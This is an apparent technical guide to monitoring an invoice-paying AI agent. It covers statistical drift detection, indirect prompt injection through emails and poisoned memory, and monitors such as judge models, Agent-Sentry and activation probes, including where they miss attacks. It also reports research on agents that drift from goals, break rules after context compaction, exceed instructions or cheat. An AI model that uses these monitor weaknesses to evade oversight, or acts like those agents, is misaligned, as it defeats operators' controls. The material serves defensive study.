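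*E-processes* are a newer way to measure evidence as it accumulates. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that something has changed.

Suppose the gambler starts with €1 and stakes all their money on each run of the invoice agent. For every euro staked, the gambler gets back €0.50 if the agent refers the invoice and about €1.056 if it doesn't. If the referral share is still 10%, the expected return is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1.056 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share has fallen to 5%, the expected return is about €1.028, and their money tends to grow exponentially.

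Ville's inequality implies that, if nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check after every run and stop whenever it likes, and its chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. An ordinary p-value gives this guarantee only for a single test at a time chosen in advance.

The payoffs in this game are the ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds up, and Ramdas and colleagues note that they are the best bets when both rates are known. If the new rate is unknown, the gambler can divide the money among several guesses, such as 9%, 7% and 5%, or adjust the bets based on past runs. The guarantee holds as long as the gambler places each bet before seeing the result and the expected return is at most €1 while nothing has changed. The 234 small invoices would still be a problem, because the odds would be wrong for that batch.

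A gambler who never starts over becomes useless for long-term monitoring, because after one normal day the wealth would be so small that getting back to €1 would take about 12,400 runs at the new rate. CUSUM avoids this by resetting the sum. *E-detectors* (2022) extends the idea by starting a new gambler with €1 at every run and combining the gamblers' wealth, for example by taking the largest amount or the total. If the monitor raises an alarm when the combined wealth reaches €300,000, the average run length is at least 300,000.

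This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) points out that the stronger guarantee often means a longer delay in detecting a change. For a monitor meant to run for years, it is probably better to accept an occasional false alarm.

### Betting on changes in text

Referrals are easy to count, but the company might also want to know if the agent's emails to suppliers change in a way that nobody thought to measure. Jensen-Shannon divergence can compare frequencies only after someone has chosen the categories. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the gambler learns what to measure while the monitor is running.

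Before each new text arrives, the gambler uses the earlier ones to guess when and how the stream changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the review mention ambiance?", and a classifier learns which answers distinguish recent texts from older ones. The gambler wins if the classifier scores the new text above its average for a fixed *calibration set* of normal texts, and loses if it scores the text below that average. For the invoice agent, a useful question might be "Does the email promise a payment date?"

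The gambler must not use the calibration set to choose its bets, because it could then win by exploiting quirks of that set. Even then, the average on the calibration set only approximates the true average for normal texts, so the guaranteed average run length holds only in the limit of a large set. In the researchers' tests, 30 texts were enough to keep false alarms at or below the intended rate.

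In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The version with questions from a language model detected this faster than any other practical method. It was even faster than a fixed monitor whose designers knew the topic of the change and described it in advance, apparently because the monitor's numerical form of that description was poor.

The researchers also tested the method on clinical notes that an AI scribe drafted at the University of California, San Francisco in the 60 days before and the 60 days after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. The fastest used numerical representations of the text, alone or combined with the language model's questions. The questions were more useful for explaining the change: after the update, clinicians less often had to restructure the notes or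 remove unnecessary content. Rheumatologists had reported similar improvements, so the drift was probably benign.

These results are promising for finding changes nobody anticipated, but the changes involved were fairly large. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model may identify something that accompanies the real cause rather than the cause itself.

### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

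If a judge model scores the runs, the average score may fall because the agent has got worse or because the judge has become stricter, for example after its provider updates it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these two causes using *reference items*, a fixed set of old examples that people have already scored.

At regular intervals, the current judge rescores one of the reference items, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human scores. Changes in the agent can't affect this gap, because the items and their human scores stay the same. If the gap changes, the judge must have changed. For the invoice agent, the reference items could be 200 old traces that auditors have already checked against the payment policy.

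Li tested this on two datasets, one of answers from AI assistants and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and in the streams with a change, it came at item 300. One change was a real switch to a newer judge model, which was slightly more lenient. Three methods received the same scores on the reference items:

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams: answers | False alarms on unchanged streams: summaries | New judge detected: answers | New judge detected: summaries |
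|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test after every score | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, is an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores. It usually raised an alarm sooner than the e-process, but in 16 of 60 streams of answers it raised one before the judge had changed. Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms low, but it needed 60 unchanged streams to set its threshold and rarely detected the new judge in the streams of answers.

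The e-process had a low error rate but was slow. On the answers, it typically needed 498 items to detect the new judge. It needed 370 to detect a larger change, in which a new prompt told the judge to be stricter.

When the judge becomes stricter, the ordinary monitor may also raise an alarm, as if the agent had got worse. Li's rule attributes the alarm to the judge if the alarm from the reference items comes first, or follows within a set number of items. With a limit of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the agent in 29 of 120 streams of answers in which the judge had become stricter. With a limit of 300, it did so in 10 of those streams, and in none of the 120 streams of summaries. However, a longer limit means the company has to wait longer before it can conclude that the agent has changed.

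The number of reference items also matters. In another test on the answers, the judge rescored items from a set of only 50, and did so a quarter as often. The rule then wrongly attributed 98 of 120 changes in the judge to the agent. Even in the better setup, if the agent and the judge change together, the rule attributes the change only to the judge. A change in the judge that affects only one type of case may also take longer to detect. People also have to rescore the reference items when the policy changes.

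Reference items don't show whether the work itself has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM to track how often clinicians disagree with a judge model, but notes that rising disagreement could come from the judge, the clinical system or the mix of cases. For the invoice agent, regularly rerunning a fixed set of test invoices would help narrow down the cause of an alarm before anyone starts a full investigation. If the agent refers the same share of test invoices as before but a smaller share of real ones, the mix of real invoices has probably changed.

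### When there is no good period to compare with

All these methods need a period of normal behaviour as a reference, but there was none in a November 2026 study, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Şenol (2026) gave three models conversations of 100 turns in which they had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Every turn had an exact correct answer.

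The models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in conversations whose questions never became harder. When the models received a correct summary of the current state at each turn instead of the earlier conversation, their accuracy from turn 21 onwards was 65% to 71%.

Accuracy began to decline at the first turn, before any detector could learn what was normal. It also declined in the conversations meant to supply the normal data, so in most configurations no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms at the 5% target. Other measures, such as the consistency and coherence of the answers, detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers moved in the wrong direction, rising from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A model that is wrong about the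 state can still reason coherently from that mistake and give the same wrong answer each time.

A single conversation also contains little evidence. Şenol calculates how large a drop in accuracy has to be before a simple test on the last 20 turns is likely to detect it:

smallest detectable drop ≈ (1.64 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √(20 × *m*)

Here *m* is the number of conversations the monitor combines, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer's correctness before and after the drop. The formula is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80%, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18. The study's detectors check many turns, so they need stricter thresholds. In simulations, they needed drops of about 50, 20 and 10 points, respectively.

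The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, which are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the decline may not carry over. For a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, even the hardest questions were too easy to be usable in the study. Whatever the size of the decline, if behaviour gets worse from the first step of every run, a monitor that compares later steps with earlier ones in the same run has no sound baseline.

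The invoice agent mostly avoids this because it starts afresh with each invoice. If it worked through a whole day's invoices in one conversation, the company should compare its result for the hundredth invoice with a result that people had checked, or with its result for the same invoice in a fresh run. The company should also keep the list of paid invoices in a database instead of relying on the agent to remember them.

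### Agents that are supposed to change

Some agents learn from their work, so their normal behaviour keeps changing. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions and stored what they learned. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. The researchers summarised the group's behaviour as a single number and raised an alarm if it moved too far from the average for a reference period.

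With a fixed reference period, the monitor repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Most of these disappeared when the reference always covered the previous 200 steps. But this moving reference also hid harmful changes that were slow enough. In one test, an agent began giving useless replies to up to 75% of the other agents' questions. The monitor clearly detected this change when it took 10 steps, but when it took 800, the behaviour stayed mostly within the monitor's limits, even though the other agents' accuracy fell.

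CUSUM doesn't solve this problem if its reference moves too. If the referral share falls by one percentage point a month, as in the earlier example, and the reference is the average of the past seven days, each day's share is only about 0.13 points below the reference. In a CUSUM designed to detect a one-point fall, the sum grows on average only if the gap is more than about half a point, so it would probably not raise an alarm while the share fell from 10% to 2%. If the reference were fixed at 10%, the same CUSUM would raise an alarm within about a month.

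Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every harmful change. They have proved only that monitors with a moving reference can miss sufficiently slow changes, and the proof relies on assumptions that their simulations don't fully meet. An attacker who knows how the reference moves could exploit this.

The trade-off is less severe for the invoice agent because it has little reason to learn to refer fewer invoices. The company can therefore keep the reference for referrals frozen and let the references move for measures that should change with the work, such as how often the agent looks up exchange rates.

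## Detecting manipulation of the agent

Methods for detecting drift work best when nobody is trying to hide the change. An attacker who wants to redirect one payment has good reason to leave the rest of the run unchanged, so a monitor for manipulation has to examine what each action does and what led to it.

### Routes of manipulation

The best-known way to manipulate an agent is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of the user's request. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists web pages, documents, emails, database entries and responses from outside services as possible carriers. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes two attacks that worked on real products. In one, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot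 send out internal data without a click from the user. In the other, a message in a public GitHub issue made an agent publish data from private repositories.

Anthropic also names corrupted memory and tampering with the tools supplied to agents as risks specific to agents. Suppose the invoice agent uses an outside vendor's program to read scanned invoices. If someone tampers with an update to that program, the agent gets wrong account numbers from a tool it has always used, and the trace looks normal unless it includes the tool's version. Corrupted memory can cause harm long after the corruption. If the agent keeps notes between runs, a false note in March that a supplier has changed banks can misdirect a payment in May, and the trace from May will contain no suspicious email.

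An attacker can also target the monitor. Getting bad runs into the baseline's training data can make the monitor treat fraud as normal.

### Why every call can look ordinary

Suppose an attacker sends a copy of a genuine invoice that is due, with an email saying that the supplier has changed banks. The run might compare with a good one as follows:

| Call | Good run | Manipulated run |
|---|---|---|
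| `read_invoice` | €6,400 from a regular supplier | The same |
| `look_up_supplier` | Supplier file gives account ending 3301 | The same |
| `match_documents` | Everything agrees | The same |
| `send_payment` | €6,400 to account ending 3301 | €6,400 to account ending 7729 |

Both runs use the same tools in the same order to pay the same amount, so they can't be distinguished using a baseline of frequencies or transitions. The account number is new, but that alone doesn't show fraud because suppliers sometimes change banks. The fraud is detectable because the number came from the email instead of the supplier file. A monitor can check this only if the trace records the source of each argument, as the log of the €14,200 payment does.

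### Three questions about an action

| Question | What the monitor needs | Good behaviour it may flag |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action serve the user's request? | The request and the proposed action | Asking a supplier for a missing delivery note, which nobody explicitly requested |
| Where did its arguments come from? | The source of each argument, and which sources outsiders can write to | Paying the account printed on a new supplier's first invoice |
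| Has this agent done this before in such a context? | Confirmed past runs, grouped by task | Paying the yearly insurance premium |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed monitor that relies mainly on the first question. Before the coding agent takes a risky action, a judge model checks whether the user authorised it. The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that text planted in them can't reach the judge, and removes the agent's own messages so that they can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision.

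The judge's false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out sensitive data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission.

Removing tool results also prevents the judge from checking where an argument came from. That would be a serious gap for the invoice agent, whose standing request is to pay the invoices that arrive. If the judge doesn't have the supplier file or the email, paying the thief's account would appear to serve that request just as well as paying the supplier's.

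*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses a simple check related to the second question, which is whether an action involves a person or web address outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network combines the result with the text of each step. In a test on 1,722 runs, it flagged 763 of the 775 hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 947. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had ignored planted instructions. Some of the false alarms came from ordinary visits to outside websites. In 11 of the 12 hijacked runs it missed, the hijacked actions were internal, such as freezing a card.

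Those figures probably overstate how well DriftNet would do in practice. A single language model generated all the runs, and the data contain patterns unrelated to attacks. A lookup that used only each run's fictional user, organisation and contacts classified 86.9% of the runs correctly.

The learned baselines described earlier address the third question. An attack can still follow a familiar sequence, as the redirected payment shows. Unfamiliar sequences can also occur without an attack. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry although nobody has tampered with it.

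### Agent-Sentry, layer by layer

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, March 2026) combines all three questions in a system that checks each action before it takes effect. The agent must report where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system also distinguishes tools that read trusted data, such as a contact list, from tools that read content outsiders can write, such as emails.

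**Layer 1** is a classifier made of decision trees, trained on both benign and attacked runs. It uses 17 features, including the preceding steps, the share of arguments from untrusted sources, and whether a value that the agent attributes to the user appears in an untrusted text. It doesn't interpret the text, so it can't follow instructions planted there. The system allows an action if the estimated probability of an attack is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is at least 0.66, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.

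**Layer 2** checks values such as payees against a list from earlier benign runs. It allows the action if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources, and otherwise sends it to the judge. The source matters because a familiar value can still be wrong. In one example, an attacker tries to make the agent email someone whom users sometimes legitimately email. A list alone would either let the attack through or block the legitimate emails.

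**Layer 3** is a judge model that receives the user's request, the proposed action, the sources of the action's arguments, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from any untrusted text involved. It decides whether a value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives orders. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the judge should allow an account number from the bill but block one that follows the words "use this account instead".

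Sequeira and colleagues also built a version whose first layer uses eleven hand-written checks, and used labelled runs to determine which combinations of results indicate an attack. They tested both versions on runs left out of training from their own collection of 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They then took systems trained on that collection and tested them on 670 runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn.

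| | Learned classifier | Hand-written checks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions settled by layer 1 | 96.1% | 54.0% |
| Decisions settled by layer 2 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| Decisions that reach the judge | 3.1% | 31.0% |
| Own collection: benign runs allowed | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Own collection: attacks blocked | 96.8% | 95.3% |
| Other benchmarks: benign runs allowed | 64.4% | 79.1% |
| Other benchmarks: attacks blocked | 90.9% | 95.0% |

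The paper's abstract reports that the system allowed 95.1% of benign runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks. Those figures come from hand-written checks fitted and tested on the same runs, so they are weak evidence of how the checks would perform on new runs. Even the test on other benchmarks was not entirely new to the system, because the paper's own collection reuses the attackers' goals from AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

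The share of benign runs allowed fell on AgentDojo because its users give requests such as "read payments.txt and pay the bill", so the payee and the amount both come from content that outsiders can write. In the researchers' own collection, the user usually supplies at least one of these details. Nobody types account numbers for the invoice agent, so its work is closer to AgentDojo's. The learned version allowed 77.8% of benign runs on the AgentDojo banking tasks, a rate that would block about 2,200 good invoices a day. At the 97.9% it achieved for banking in the researchers' collection, it would block about 210. The supplier file should help, because it gives the agent a trusted source for the account number.

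The judge alone did about as well as the whole system on the researchers' collection, allowing 98.0% of benign runs and blocking 95.4% of attacks. With a less carefully written prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%. The first two layers help mainly by reducing the average delay from 2.4 to 0.07 seconds per run and making the system less dependent on the judge's prompt. A much stricter design, CaMeL, derives the permitted steps from the user's request. It blocked 99.3% of attacks on the other benchmarks but allowed only 31.0% of benign runs.

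Agent-Sentry's main weakness is that it relies on the agent to report where its arguments came from. Sequeira and colleagues check these reports against the source texts but acknowledge that an attacker might still influence them. For payments, the gateway could instead compare each account number with the one the supplier lookup returned. The version with hand-written checks also allows an action by default if none of its combinations apply, and a cautious company would send such actions to the judge. Neither change would reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one, which Sequeira and colleagues say can get past the judge.

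### Signs of manipulation inside the model

Another approach uses the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2024) compared activations from before and after a model read an outside text. A simple probe could tell from the difference whether the text contained an inserted task, with an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. It also worked for malicious instructions, although its training data contained none. However, the models were answering questions about passages of text, not using tools.

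Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, tested probes on agents in AgentDojo. Each probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations just before the agent begins its reply. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were not in the probes' training data, the best probes for eight open-weight models had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. The researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

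These probes detect whether the agent has just read planted instructions, not whether it will obey them, but that can be enough to trigger a precaution. Dong and colleagues inserted a warning into the model's reasoning when the probe's score passed 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%, while the completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%. Inserting the warning at every turn instead lowered task completion to 54.3%.

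Kale and Vishwanath show that high AUROCs can be misleading. In the usual tests, planted instructions appear at predictable points in a conversation and make tool results longer. A classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length scored 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications without looking at the model at all. To remove these clues, the researchers compared each attack with a *clean twin*, the same moment in the same task without the planted text. They also used *look-alikes*, which have the formatting of an attack but contain a harmless notice. Adding both to the training data greatly reduced false alarms:

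| Median share flagged, familiar applications | Standard probe | Probe trained with twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90% | 33% |

The last row is the most worrying for the invoice agent, because suppliers' emails contain many harmless instructions, such as "please quote the invoice number with your payment". In applications that were not in its training data, the improved probe flagged only 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text.

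Performance can also depend heavily on where the instructions appear. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe on an agent that operates a computer. The AUROC was 0.998 for instructions visible on the screen but only 0.705 and 0.771 for two other types. Detecting 95% of the instructions of those two types would have led to false-alarm rates of 75% and 84%. The test set had only 20 runs, so these numbers are uncertain.

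Predictions of whether an agent will carry out a planted task are harder to turn into a usable alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that makes this prediction. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate it detected none of the 38 bad cases. AUROC can still be high because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause far too many alarms. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive, because the plan had required at least 40 bad cases.

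A company that rents a closed model usually can't read its activations. Dong and colleagues gave other models' traces to Qwen3-8B and applied its probe, and the results were comparable to those from each model's own probe. The company might therefore be able to run a small open model alongside the agent and probe that instead. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

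### How much harm can pass before an alarm

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can adapt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a limit on how many excess bad runs can occur before an alarm, even if the attacker knows the monitor's rule and current score.

The monitor is a version of the betting method. The company chooses a reference rate *p*₀ for bad runs, the number of runs *H* to monitor, and the largest acceptable chance α of a false alarm during those runs. Imagine *H* gamblers who share €1 equally, each betting on a different rate above *p*₀. After *K* bad runs out of *t*, a gambler who bet on rate *r* has multiplied their money by

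(*r*/*p*₀)ᴷ × ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*t* − *K*)

When the gamblers' total reaches €1/α, the monitor raises an alarm and the company stops the agent permanently. The order of the bad runs doesn't matter. If there are too many, some gambler has bet on roughly the right rate and becomes rich. Singh proves that, up to the alarm or the end of the *H* runs,

*K* − *p*₀*t* ≤ √(½*H*(ln(*H*/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀)

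The left side is the number of bad runs beyond those expected at the reference rate. The limit on this excess grows roughly with the square root of *H*, so it becomes a smaller share of all runs as *H* grows. With *p*₀ = 10% and α = 5%, the excess is at most about 270 in 10,000 runs (2.7%), or about 3,090 in a million (0.3%).

The formula is very loose for rare events. If *p*₀ is 0.1%, as for the invoice agent, it allows about 1,145 bad runs in 10,000 beyond the ten expected. The monitor itself performs much better than this guarantee. Calculating the gamblers' money directly shows that it would raise the alarm by the 27th bad run, an excess of 17.

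The monitor must bet on many rates, because betting on only one higher rate can allow an excess that grows in proportion to the number of runs. Similarly, the CUSUM designed for a fall to 5% could miss a fall to 8%.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **The company has reliable records of which runs were bad.** The monitor can count a misdirected payment only once someone discovers it. If suppliers take a month to complain, another 300,000 invoices will have gone through.
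- **The agent stops permanently at the alarm.** The limit doesn't cover harm after a restart, and an alarm can't recover money that has already gone.
- **The reference rate is well chosen.** The limit on false alarms holds only if the chance of a bad run without an attack never exceeds *p*₀. But if the company sets *p*₀ at 0.2% when the normal rate is 0.1%, it tolerates ten extra bad invoices a day.

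The limit also counts runs, not money, so one stolen payment of €1 million counts the same as one of €100.

Singh tested the method on sequences of 24 AgentDojo banking tasks, with an attacker that could see the monitor's rule and score. Security violations fell from 12.00 per sequence to 3.81 with the method and to 4.71 with a monitor that bet on a single rate. Part of the reduction came from carrying out fewer tasks, about 12 per sequence on average instead of 24. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 sequences without attacks.

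### Protecting the baseline

A monitor can't detect fraud reliably if an attacker can change its baseline of normal behavior. Sequeira and colleagues suggest updating Agent-Sentry periodically with newly observed runs, which makes sense because legitimate work changes. But if the updates were automatic, an undetected fraud would enter the training data as a benign run.

The first protection is to learn only from trusted runs. The company could wait 60 days before confirming each run as trusted, so that complaints have time to arrive. It could also require a new pattern to occur with several unrelated suppliers before accepting it as normal. Otherwise, one supplier could make an unusual practice look routine by sending hundreds of invoices.

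The company should also keep frozen versions of the baseline, each with a list of its training runs, in a place where the agent can't change them. If an investigator later finds that a run was bad, the company can identify every version that learned from it, rebuild those versions without it, and recheck the runs that passed under the old versions. Rebuilding is especially important for a method like TraceAegis, which never drops a relation it has learned.

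The reviewer who approves an update should check what it would newly allow, such as payments to more payees or a different order of steps. The company can also test the update on a fixed set of known attacks and good runs. The reviewer should compare the update with an older frozen version as well as the latest one, for the same reason that a rolling baseline alone isn't enough.

Tools and memory need similar controls. The company could require approval for every new version of a tool, and forbid the agent from storing bank details in its notes, so it has to look them up each time. The supplier file needs the strictest protection, because any account number in it would pass a check on its source. Before changing a supplier's account number, an employee should call the supplier on a phone number the company already has, not one from the message requesting the change.

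## Detecting failures that arise without an attacker

An attack usually leaves something to look for, such as planted text or an account number that came from an email. When the invoice agent goes wrong without an attacker, every tool, payee and document in the run may be familiar. Researchers have studied three such failures in some detail:

| Failure | Example for the invoice agent | What a monitor can look for |
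|---|---|---|
| Losing the goal in a long run | After 300 invoices in one conversation, the agent pays a supplier that a manager had put on hold | Decisions that a fresh run would not make; instructions missing from a summary |
| Silent failure | The agent reports a payment that never left the account | A claim that the bank statement doesn't support |
| Failure of a group | Three agents share the work, and each relies on another to check the account number | A required check that no agent made |

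### Goal drift under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's departure, often gradual, from the goal it was given. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to detect during a run because it develops from steps that each look plausible. To measure it, researchers need a task in which every action clearly serves one goal or another.

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift in an agent that manages a simulated share portfolio. The agent's instructions give it one goal, such as minimising the companies' carbon emissions, while emails and news articles favour another, such as higher profits. None of these messages contains an instruction to change goals. Each share suits only one of the two goals, so the researchers can use the agent's purchases to measure drift,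 without relying on what it says about its aims.

They first run the agent without pressure and calculate φ_b, the share of its available budget that it invests in line with its goal. They then calculate the same share under pressure, φ_e:

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e (or zero, if the result is negative)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure but 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, four models had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With this instruction, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

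Arike and colleagues also measured drift through inaction. In some runs, the agent had to pursue the second goal for a while, then return to the first and sell the shares that no longer suited that goal. An agent that bought only the right shares from then on could still fail by keeping the wrong ones.

The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a manager tells it to hold all non-urgent payments until a loan arrives, and the agent never releases them. It has made no forbidden payment, so rules that only forbid certain payments raise no alarm. To catch this, the company needs a rule with a deadline, such as "the agent pays or refers every approved invoice by its due date".

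### Drift inherited from another agent

Most newer models resist this kind of pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the share-trading test with models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They calculated drift at each step as

drift = ½ − ½ × (*A* − *M*)/*B*

where *A* is the amount invested in line with the goal, *M* the amount invested against it, and *B* the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is simply the share invested against the goal. The score returns to zero when the agent corrects itself, which makes it more suitable for live monitoring than a score that accumulates over the run. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero.

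The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

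In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini followed a temporary goal for 32 steps and then failed to switch back properly. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, which is another case of drift through inaction.

A simple test of obedience did not predict these results well. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a user message gave opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models, but it still inherited drift.

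The evidence is limited because the first handover test started from a single GPT-4o-mini run, which each model continued only ten times. An inherited history had a quite different effect in a second setting, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room, so the size of the problem probably depends heavily on the task. Stronger models have also been released since.

Handovers between models are common enough to matter. A company might save money by having a cheap model process most invoices and a stronger one take over when a case gets difficult. If the cheap model has started approving invoices without delivery records, the stronger one may treat this as established practice. A monitor that compares the stronger model's decisions with earlier ones in the same conversation will find them consistent. After every handover, the company should instead compare a small sample of the stronger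 model's decisions with fresh runs on the same invoices, as it would for any long conversation.

### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent can also lose an instruction when the text drops out of its *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. When a long run approaches this limit, the agent's framework usually replaces the earlier history with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The summary tends to keep what the agent needs to continue the task, but may omit restrictions on how to do it.

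In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then handled unrelated requests, and then received a request that would break it. Agents with the full history never broke a rule. After one compaction of the history, they broke a rule in 30% of runs, and in 59% for the two worst models.

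Chen checked whether 405 summaries kept the rule, including some from runs in which an attacker had tried to get it removed. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

The model that writes the summary can therefore matter more than the model that acts on it. Chen combined three models in both roles, with 15 runs for each combination:

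| Summary written by | Violations by DeepSeek agent | Violations by GLM agent | Violations by Claude agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe when it wrote its own summaries, but broke the rule in about half the runs when another model wrote them. A company that replaces only the summariser, perhaps with a cheaper model, should treat the replacement as a change to the agent.

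Company-specific rules are at greatest risk. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's personal data, which models often follow without being told. The invoice agent's €10,000 limit is a company-specific rule.

Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so 30% is probably higher than many companies would see. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit on summary length rose from 15 words to 300.

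Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a similar pattern with longer histories. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction at 100,000 tokens, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them when sent a message such as "continue". The summary had lost the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%, close to Chen's figure). Keeping the instruction greatly reduced the risk but did not remove it. The agent still deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived, and in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated it after compaction.

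In the wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, though GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another. Summaries of shorter histories kept more. With 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, retention reached about 90% in one set of conversations.

#### Why task success does not reveal the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent can lose instructions without getting worse results. In the study, coding agents worked on long tasks that triggered many compactions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction came early and often or late and rarely. But on a task with three rules against cheating, the summary from the first compaction omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting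 an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

Salle and colleagues' explanation is that a coding agent can reread its files to find out what it has built, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. This fits the results from 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries lost 6% of the user's requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

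The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not explain it. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to mention that rule in its summary.

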